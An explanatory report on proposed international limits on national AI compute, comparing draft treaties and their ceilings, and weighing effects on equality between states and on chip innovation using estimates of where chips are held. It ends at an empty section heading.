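# Limits on national AI compute: equality between states and the incentive to build better chips

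## Compute, limits on it and the trade-off they raise

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, mainly in a handful of countries. Researchers have proposed international agreements to cap how much compute a state may hold or use, usually to prevent a catastrophe from very capable AI. A cap could also bring lagging countries closer to the leaders, and it could shrink the market that pays for better chips. No compute limit has ever bound the leading states along with everyone else, so the evidence on both effects is indirect.

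### What AI chips do

A modern AI system is a neural network, which is essentially a huge collection of numbers (the weights) that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Computing the output means repeatedly multiplying large grids of numbers. AI chips do this faster than ordinary processors because they perform many multiplications at once. According to *Ai Accelerators*, an overview from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, a data-centre AI chip has tens of thousands of cores working in parallel, and its memory feeds them several terabytes of data a second.

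Training sets a model's weights. An algorithm adjusts them little by little as the network processes vast amounts of data, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model, called inference, computes outputs without changing the weights. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that one training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular models give so many answers that inference uses most of the world's AI compute.

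Developers also spend heavily on experiments and on models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of the research compute budget at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but a rule that covers only the final run does not limit most of a developer's compute.

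### Units

FLOP counts arithmetic operations, so it measures the size of a job, such as a whole training run. FLOP/s counts operations per second, so it measures the speed of hardware. They relate as distance does to speed:

FLOP in a run = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s. Sastry and colleagues assume that training achieves 30% of that, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 39 days, and 10,000 H100s about 390 days. A state limited only in speed could therefore still finish the run by taking longer. Limiting each run to below 10²⁶ FLOP would prevent this, however many chips the state owned.

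Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ, so negotiators could dispute the conversion.

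### Why governments look to chips

AI development also needs data and algorithms, but anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can refuse to let others use them, and processing time taken by one user is unavailable to anyone else. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Large clusters also need buildings, cooling and tens of megawatts of power, all of which are hard to hide.

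Very few firms can make the chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces the bottlenecks. ASML alone builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, together used more than 90% of the packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. A rule could also leave ordinary computing alone, because data-centre AI chips made up under 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

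The count still has gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Small sites are a harder problem. Satellites can reliably detect a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely by its cooling equipment, but 100 H100-equivalents fit in an ordinary-looking shipping container.

### What a limit can cap

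A compute-concentration limit caps how much compute one state, company or site may hold or use. Such limits differ greatly in their effects. Suppose a hypothetical world has two countries, Northland with 10 million H100-equivalents and Southland with 1 million.

| What the rule caps | Example | Effect on the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 10²⁶ FLOP | Both may train equally large models. Northland can still do ten times as many runs, or serve ten times as many users. |
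| One cluster | 100,000 H100-equivalents | Northland may fill 100 such sites and Southland 10. The ratio stays at ten to one. |
| A country's total stock | 2 million H100-equivalents | Northland must give up 8 million. Southland may double. The ratio falls to two to one, and can reach parity. |
| A country's share of the world total | 60% | Northland may hold 1.5 million while Southland holds 1 million, and more as Southland grows. |

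Only the ceilings on stock and share directly affect the gap between countries. The share rule sets no ceiling on the world total, and it makes Northland's growth depend on Southland's. Northland would therefore gain from selling chips to Southland, and Southland could hold Northland back by refusing to build more compute.

Most existing proposals concern training runs and clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. By contrast, under recent regulation, a developer whose training run crosses a compute threshold has to report and test but may continue. A standard threshold is now 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

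A cap on a country's total AI compute would affect much more than the best-known AI labs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest serves other companies and purposes, and a national cap would force a government to choose among them.

### Mutual limits and denial

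A state that agrees to a mutual limit accepts it for itself as well as for others, whereas a state that practises denial restricts another's access to chips while keeping its own. Sastry and colleagues class denial as "negative redistribution" and contrast it with "positive redistribution", which gives poorer countries more compute, for example by reserving subsidised cloud capacity for them.

American export controls are the main case of denial. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations, and it revised the rules a year later. It has since relaxed them somewhat. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, a January 2026 rule permits case-by-case exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports such controls on security grounds, arguing that governments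 should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium and track every shipment to keep the chips from rogue actors.

Some arrangements fall in between. Under a tiered cap, one state sorts other countries into groups and sets a stricter or looser limit for each. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is mutual among its members but imposes export controls on countries that stay out.

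Most of the evidence concerns denial, and it applies only partly to mutual limits. A country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and Sastry and colleagues expect export controls to push China towards a supply chain free of American involvement. Under a mutual cap on stock, domestic chips would count against the same ceiling as imported ones, so much of that reason would disappear. Chipmakers lose some foreign customers under denial, but a mutual cap would also restrict their customers at home. Studies of denial may therefore overstate how hard lagging states would work to catch up under a mutual limit, and understate the sales that chipmakers would lose.

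### Two causal chains

The case for a limit as a means to equality between states runs like this:

*limit → smaller gap in compute → smaller gap in AI capability → less domination*

A limit narrows the gap in compute between states only if it constrains the leader more than the others and states obey it. A cap on training runs alone would not narrow the gap, because it leaves each state's stock of compute unchanged. Stricter limits would also fail if states kept secret stockpiles.

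A common assumption is that compute largely determines what a country's AI can do. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, even expresses national power in AI agents in zettaFLOPS, a unit of computing speed. *Superintelligence Strategy* supports the assumption by citing analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its benchmark scores. But algorithms matter as well. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a state that kept a two-year lead in algorithms secret would get as much from its chips as a rival would from nine times as many. If the improvements spread, all states gain equally, and the one with the most compute stays ahead. A cap on hardware therefore equalises capability only to the extent that knowledge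 of algorithms spreads between states.

The last step assumes that domination depends on AI. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that other destabilising shifts in power could happen even if AI capabilities were fully equal.

The worry about chip progress has its own chain:

*limit → fewer chip sales → less research → slower hardware progress*

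Sastry and colleagues sketch something close to it when they discuss a "compute quota", a legal ceiling on the number of AI chips that the world may produce each year. They expect higher prices, lower profits for chipmakers and less investment in factories. (Investment in factories is not the same thing as research into better chips, so their argument covers the chain only partly.)

The cap reduces chip sales only if it lowers total demand. If countries below their ceilings buy the chips the leader no longer can, chipmakers lose little. Even if they sell fewer chips, they may not earn less, because scarcity sometimes lets producers charge more. Sastry and colleagues concede that a quota could in theory raise profits, but they think this is unlikely for chips because a market with so few sellers probably has high prices already.

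Chip sales affect research through the market-size effect, in which firms spend more on research when the market for the result is larger. Directed innovation can work against this, because research shifts towards whatever prices or rules have made scarce or valuable. Much depends on whether the treaty's ceiling counts chips or FLOP/s. If it counts chips, a faster chip gives a state more compute within its allowance, and demand for better designs could even rise. If it counts FLOP/s, a faster chip uses up the allowance sooner, and its only remaining benefits are a lower price or a smaller electricity bill.

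Finally, the limits would slow hardware progress only if nobody else paid for the missing research, and governments might. The United States and the European Union have each committed about $50 billion to semiconductor manufacturing, though more to build factories at home than to develop faster AI chips.

These causal chains also affect each other. More expensive chips hurt the buyers who can least afford them, probably including the states that a limit should help. But better hardware fits the same compute into smaller buildings, where inspectors are less likely to find it. Slower progress therefore makes the limit easier to enforce but keeps computing more expensive.

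### What a limit could do to a hegemon

Hegemonic power is a dominant state's ability to set the terms on which other states trade, arm themselves and gain access to technology. A compute limit could weaken this power, keep it at its current level or strengthen it.

Erosion means the dominant state gives up more than the others do. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their own plan, which "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A mutual veto might have a similar effect. In one version that Aarne and Petrie consider, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding an operating licence. They do not expect states to use the veto regularly. Its value is that lagging states could bargain with it, asking the leader to slow down or share technology.

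A limit that holds states roughly where they stand also preserves the power of those that already dominate. Aarne and Petrie describe guarantees that would uphold the current balance by keeping any one state from getting too far ahead, though a country with more total compute could still deploy its models more widely and profit from that. The appeal of such a limit is that it could avoid the worse outcomes that Petrie and colleagues (2025) fear in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, where AI speeds up its own development and gives one state a massive lead, and rivals who see this coming might attack first.

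A limit on compute strengthens the hegemon if it increases the hegemon's control over how much compute other states may have. Denying compute to other states does this most obviously, since the few countries that host the chip supply chain can already decide who receives it. A mutual agreement could also do it, through the power to inspect, grant exemptions and punish. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the governing council starts with two members, the United States and China. Such a treaty might erode the American lead over China while strengthening both countries' control over other states.

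## What the draft treaties would limit, and for whom

No state has signed any of the AI treaties that researchers and campaigners have drafted since 2023, so the texts show what advocates of a limit want but not how it would work in practice. Most advocates want to prevent a catastrophe, and greater equality between states is a side effect at best. One draft would deliberately slow chip progress.

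### Ceilings a thousandfold apart

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest full draft treaties. Members would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and regulate those that took more than 10²¹. The ban would cover developing, possessing and using these systems, with no exemption for existing models. OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, released that year, because it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

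Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict access to chips instead of capping training. A country could import advanced chips only if a new International AI Agency had certified its regulation of the most powerful AI. Belfield models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounce nuclear weapons.

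*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", the set of controls that governments would need to halt large training runs. The controls range from chips that count their own operations to quotas on chip production. Two other proposals from 2025, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and several co-authors, have ceilings a thousand times higher than Miotti's first one. The most detailed draft returns to 10²⁴ FLOP. It is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

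| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight of training above | Limit on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None |
| Secure Chips Agreement | None | 10²⁶ FLOP, under national rules | Imports only for certified countries |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | None given | Quotas on chip production and purchases, and controls built into chips |
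| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents only at monitored sites |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of thresholds. Their entries for the MIRI draft match its text. Their entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain, because that paper mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a level at which regulatory proposals often call for closer scrutiny. But Koopmanschap co-wrote both that paper and the comparison, so 10²⁵ may well be the intended threshold for a ban.

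A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4 and ten times the level at which national rules typically require reports. It would still constrain developers before long if Belfield is right that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be possible by 2030.

The numbers also depend on what counts as a FLOP. Miotti counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A lawyer could argue that an enormous training run contains hardly any operations that the treaty limits. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

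### Sixteen chips and five years

The MIRI agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Developers would need permission for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and larger runs would be banned. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10²³ FLOP.

A secret run needs chips, so members would also have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many (a set cost about $500,000 in 2025). They also wanted a number so small that breaking the ban would take years. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and training achieves 40% of it:

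16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and run at 50% of their peak. The cluster would then take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about a week to reach 10²² FLOP.

Both answers assume that a cheat uses a single small cluster. Linking dozens of small clusters over ordinary connections used to be impractical, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by a factor of about 100. The MIRI draft forbids members from linking small clusters for joint work and restricts research on decentralised training.

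Better algorithms would also reduce the margin. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the safe size of an unmonitored cluster shrinks from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods.

Hidden sites are a more immediate danger. On MIRI's assumptions, the 100 H100-equivalents that fit in a shipping container would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, and 10,000 would need little more than a day. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a site of 10,000 or more if its owner was actively concealing it. A state could therefore pass 10²⁴ FLOP before anyone noticed.

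Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. This lengthens the response window, the time a state has to act after a rival secretly starts breaking an agreement. Dismantling all AI chips and the factories that make them could extend the window to a decade or more, but they rejected that option because it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

### Equal ceilings, unequal holdings

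Miotti's draft and the one by Scher and colleagues would both set the same limit on training for every member, but neither caps a country's total stock of compute. In the earlier example, Northland would keep its tenfold advantage in chips over Southland.

The treatment of existing models probably matters more for equality. Miotti's ban on use would take the largest models away from everyone. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running them, and counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Countries without such models could not train their own, because models of that size would exceed the ceiling, so they would stay behind for as long as the treaty lasted. They could download those with published weights but would have to rent access to the rest.

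MIRI admits that the plan cedes the American lead in AI, but in the short run the agreement looks more like a freeze than an erosion of American power. The United States would keep its stock of chips and its best models, though it would lose the chance to extend its lead, along with whatever its developers would have built next. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, but their agreement would require China to stop as well.

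Lagging countries could still narrow the gap in chip stocks by buying more, but the council in MIRI's draft treaty could limit the world's annual production to what members need to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. The draft has no rule for dividing that production among states, so rich states could outbid poor ones.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would ration chips more directly. Producing countries or blocs would divide production quotas among themselves. The paper's examples are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China, which also makes AI chips. A multilateral council would then sort foreign buyers into tiers and set how many chips each could import. This could narrow the gap between countries if the council treated poorer ones generously. However, the import quotas wouldn't limit how much of its own output a producing country could keep.

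Belfield's plan would create the widest gap between states. Alongside the Secure Chips Agreement, a partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies would carry out the largest training runs. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving them to one company or one state. The plan might make the allies more equal to each other, but everyone else would depend on what the partnership chose to share.

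### Who could change the limit

All members of Miotti's treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, and a future international agency could adjust it. Miotti expects the ceiling to fall as algorithms improve. Belfield expects national reporting thresholds to rise, so that they continue to cover only a few frontier models. Al Ramiah and colleagues would convene an expert panel, which could lower the limit whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. They would also let governments adjust chip quotas in response to "geopolitical stability", a criterion broad enough to allow many politically motivated changes.

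The MIRI draft gives most of the power to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus and can veto whatever the treaty's technical body does. In an emergency, the head of the technical body may change a threshold, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other treaty members may suggest amendments, but the council need not adopt them. Any amendment the council agrees to takes effect for everyone.

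Some of these powers reach deep into other countries. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, wherever it took place. The technical body could exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but either power could veto the exemption. Even sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need the council's consensus, so Washington or Beijing could stop a third member from building a chip industry. Surprise inspections require consensus too, and the article on inspections does not take away the vote of a council member under suspicion. (In return, the council's members would pay the whole regular budget.)

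This arrangement seems to entrench two powers at everyone else's expense. Scher and colleagues defend it on practical grounds. They argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, so the distribution of power within it "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", and that a small council can act quickly. They anticipate that other states with significant power, or with leverage over AI development, may join the council, but they leave its membership to negotiators because states such as the permanent members of the UN Security Council will sign only if the terms suit their interests. They answer the charge that the plan could enable authoritarian rule by arguing that an unchecked race is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

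The defence is a good reason why the two powers must agree to any limit, but it does not justify giving them a veto over everyone else's training runs and chip factories. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the board that governs the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, but that board has 35 members. Once the treaty was in force, adding members to the council would require both founders' consent.

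Other states would therefore have to bargain for seats before they signed. The Netherlands and South Korea could probably do so, because they host bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be a member. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could instead declare itself bound by the treaty, as it does with the NPT.

### What non-members would receive

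Miotti's treaty places no restrictions on states that stay out, so they could buy chips and train above the ceiling while members held back. Scher and colleagues think that even if the United States and China both stopped, the next-closest country would catch up with them "likely in a couple of years". Their draft is therefore much harsher on outsiders.

Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need authorisation to sell non-members any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, such as the processors in phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent compute in monitored data centres abroad, though Scher and colleagues suggest members could forbid this too. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its data centres and, as a last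 resort, attack them. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

Under Belfield's much lighter condition, a country would need certified regulation but could then buy as many chips as it could afford. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require exporting states to license each sale and allow them to refuse suspicious buyers.

For a poor country, the terms for non-members could matter more than the limit itself. MIRI's ceiling would barely affect it, because it is unlikely to train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP anyway. But it would lose access to new chips if it refused to join, so it would probably sign and accept the authority of a council on which it has no seat.

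### Whether chips could keep improving

Under Miotti's treaty, chipmakers could design and sell any chip. They would lose orders for the largest training clusters, but a faster chip would still make permitted models cheaper to run. Belfield's plan would probably increase demand for chips, at least from certified countries. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and require hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment.

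Al Ramiah and colleagues propose limiting how many high-performance chips a company could make and requiring built-in controls, such as a counter that stops a chip once it has used up its licensed number of operations. They do not propose banning faster designs, and a company that could sell only a fixed number of chips would have a reason to make each one better. One model for these quotas is OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that restricts production partly to support prices. Another is a 1933 American law that paid farmers to grow less. If governments compensated chipmakers similarly, the firms might be able to maintain their research budgets despite lower sales.

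Scher and colleagues would restrict research itself, including work on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would classify each kind of research as "controlled", which governments would have to monitor, or "prohibited". More efficient chips need less electricity, so a secret data centre using them would be easier to hide. New manufacturing methods could let a state produce chips outside the monitored supply chain. Factories could keep making existing designs only if inspectors could track every chip.

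The rules on hardware would be harder to enforce than the rules on AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, while the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, although only a few thousand may be crucial. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardware companies, which depend on each other so heavily that a small group would struggle to make advanced chips alone.

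Under the MIRI draft, slower hardware progress does not depend on the market-size effect. Running old models might create huge demand for chips, but no company could lawfully meet it with a much better design once the technical body had prohibited the research. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their plan. Chipmakers would sell fewer chips and lose the use of much of their expertise. Economic evidence on how sales affect research is mainly relevant to the milder proposals, which do not ban research into better chips.

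### How a limit would end

Companies' decisions would also depend on how long they expected the limit to last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight comparable agreements on weapons and the environment. None specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has served its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave.

Finke imagines an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the compute used in training, then raise the cap in steps as the world becomes better prepared. Because experts do not yet agree on what counts as prepared, the treaty would create an organisation to propose the conditions for raising the cap. These conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The first phase would last five years. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the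 agreement by two years or let it end.

A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke is thinking of an outsider acquiring enough chips to rival the members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members could still stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships.

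Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last indefinitely, and they expect the halt might continue for decades. Before lifting it, they would look for years of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A departing member would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Members could still use force against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

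Neither the United States nor China seems likely to comply with such terms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the NPT. They mention one possible remedy, in which the two countries install kill switches in each other's clusters, similar to Aarne and Petrie's balance-of-power guarantees.

A deadlock among members after five years could end the limit under Finke's plan, but would keep it in place under MIRI's, where any relaxation needs the consent of both the United States and China. Whichever of the two countries gained more from the limit could then prolong it for as long as the other stayed in the treaty.

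Finke warns that AI developers who expect a treaty to lapse could spend the waiting time preparing to scale up. Chipmakers would have a similar incentive, since a new chip takes years to develop. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar of profit is worth 62 cents today if it arrives in five years and 15 cents if it arrives in twenty. A five-year cap might therefore delay chip sales without much harm to research, and the first chips sold after it ended could be far better than the last ones sold before it began. If investors expected the cap to last for decades, they would lose most of their reason to fund that research, even where it was still legal.

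## Measurements of who holds compute and how fast chips improve

Any limit would start from the compute countries already hold and apply to chips that are already improving quickly. Most public estimates of these holdings and of the rate of chip improvement come from Epoch AI, which pieces them together from customs records, company accounts and satellite images.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% in all other countries. The estimate, from October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production, so it includes the chips that China makes for itself.

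Smuggling makes customs records unreliable. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst could count the same servers as Malaysian or Chinese, depending on which country's records they trust.

Epoch AI has also estimated smuggling directly, using both allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the number of vendors reselling them in China and the volumes they handle. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even if the estimate of legally held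 chips is exactly right, China's total could be from 1.6 million to 2.9 million.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is roughly 1 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the chip generation, which fits the upper part of Epoch AI's range better than the median. However, some of those chips may have arrived in 2026.

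An older estimate from Epoch AI gave the United States about 75% and China 15% in May 2025. Those figures count only known clusters, so they don't show that China's share has since fallen by a third. The underlying list of 500 systems, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), covers just 10% to 20% of world capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

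China looks much closer to the United States in total data-centre capacity than in AI chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put total capacity at the end of 2026 at over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, and found that published estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. A treaty capping megawatts would therefore treat the two countries as far more equal than one capping AI chips.

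### Owners, users and designers

A chip in one country may belong to a company from another. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share is close to the 72% located in the United States, but ownership and location differ because these companies also build data centres abroad and other owners keep chips in America. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, using Epoch AI's ownership data and measuring compute by the power it draws. China's share of computing speed is probably a little lower, because its chips do less computation per watt.

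Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership by dividing chipmakers' sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Researchers run the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range. The data leave out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI cannot name the owners of a significant minority of compute.

These measurements also count rented compute as belonging to its owner, not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI owns the chips at the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them. A national cap would have to specify whether a rented chip counts against the country where it is located, the owner's country or the user's.

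*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps where countries fit into the AI supply chain. Swiss companies occupy nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies occupy one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a firm's headquarters nor its production site establishes government control by itself. The United States is unusual in that most of the world's compute is both on its territory and held by its companies.

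American companies are even further ahead in chip design. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. Huawei, China's leading designer, has a small but growing share as Chinese buyers turn to domestic chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Most AI chips outside the United States are therefore American designs, which gives the US government some influence over compute that the country neither hosts nor owns.

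### Horinger and Colossus 2

The gap between the largest sites in the United States and China is wider than the gap between the countries' total compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with Colossus 2, the largest data centre they know of by computing capacity. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, roughly 7% of the approximately 1.1 million at Colossus 2.

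Cottier and Bye began with satellite images of cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units indicate how much power a building can supply to its computers. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, about 286 megawatts in total. Three showed signs of being in use, such as coloured streaks where cooling fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a building-by-building record, then adjusts for local reports that about 76% of server racks are occupied, which leaves 170 megawatts in the three working buildings.

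Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had installed the chip models it had been selling four months earlier. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each about three-quarters as fast as an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is 13% of the estimate for Colossus 2.

The scale of investment explains only part of the difference in compute between Horinger and Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power and cost 18% as much ($6.4 billion against $35.8 billion). It gets about 40% as much compute from each megawatt and each dollar because its chips are slower and less efficient.

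Comparing one site from each country is weak evidence about the countries as a whole. Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found only two other data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but Cottier (2026) notes in *Largest AI Data Center* that Epoch AI's site data cover just 26% of world compute, so a larger site could be missing. If the estimates are right, China spreads its chips over more and smaller sites, and a cap on cluster size would constrain American companies first. The ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in *Keep the Future Human* would force Colossus 2 to shrink by about nine-tenths. Horinger performs 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic and probably about half that in 16-bit, so it would exceed the ceiling if measured in 8-bit but probably comply if measured in 16-bit.

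### Three holders under three rules

To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose the world has 100 units of compute. The leader holds 75, a second state 15 and a third 10. These shares are close to those Epoch AI estimated in May 2025.

| Rule | Leader | Second state | Third state | Total | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 | 75% |
| Common ceiling of 20 units | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 | 44% |
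| Freeze at current ratios | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 | 75% |
| Cap on single training runs | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 | 75% |

The common ceiling cuts the leader's advantage over the second state from 5:1 to 4:3 by taking 55 units from the leader, and the other states gain none. If the other two later fill their allowances, all three will hold 20 units, for a world total of 60. Chipmakers could then sell only replacements, unless the states agreed to raise the ceiling.

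A freeze at current ratios leaves every state's share of compute unchanged, even if the total grows. But if every state's compute doubles, the leader's 60-unit lead over the second state grows to 120.

As with Northland and Southland, a cap on single training runs makes every state's largest run the same size but leaves their stocks of chips as unequal as before.

The example also understates inequality, because its "third state" represents the rest of the world. If ten countries held one unit each, a ceiling of 20 would narrow the leader's advantage but still leave it with twenty times as much as each of them.

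### From compute to power

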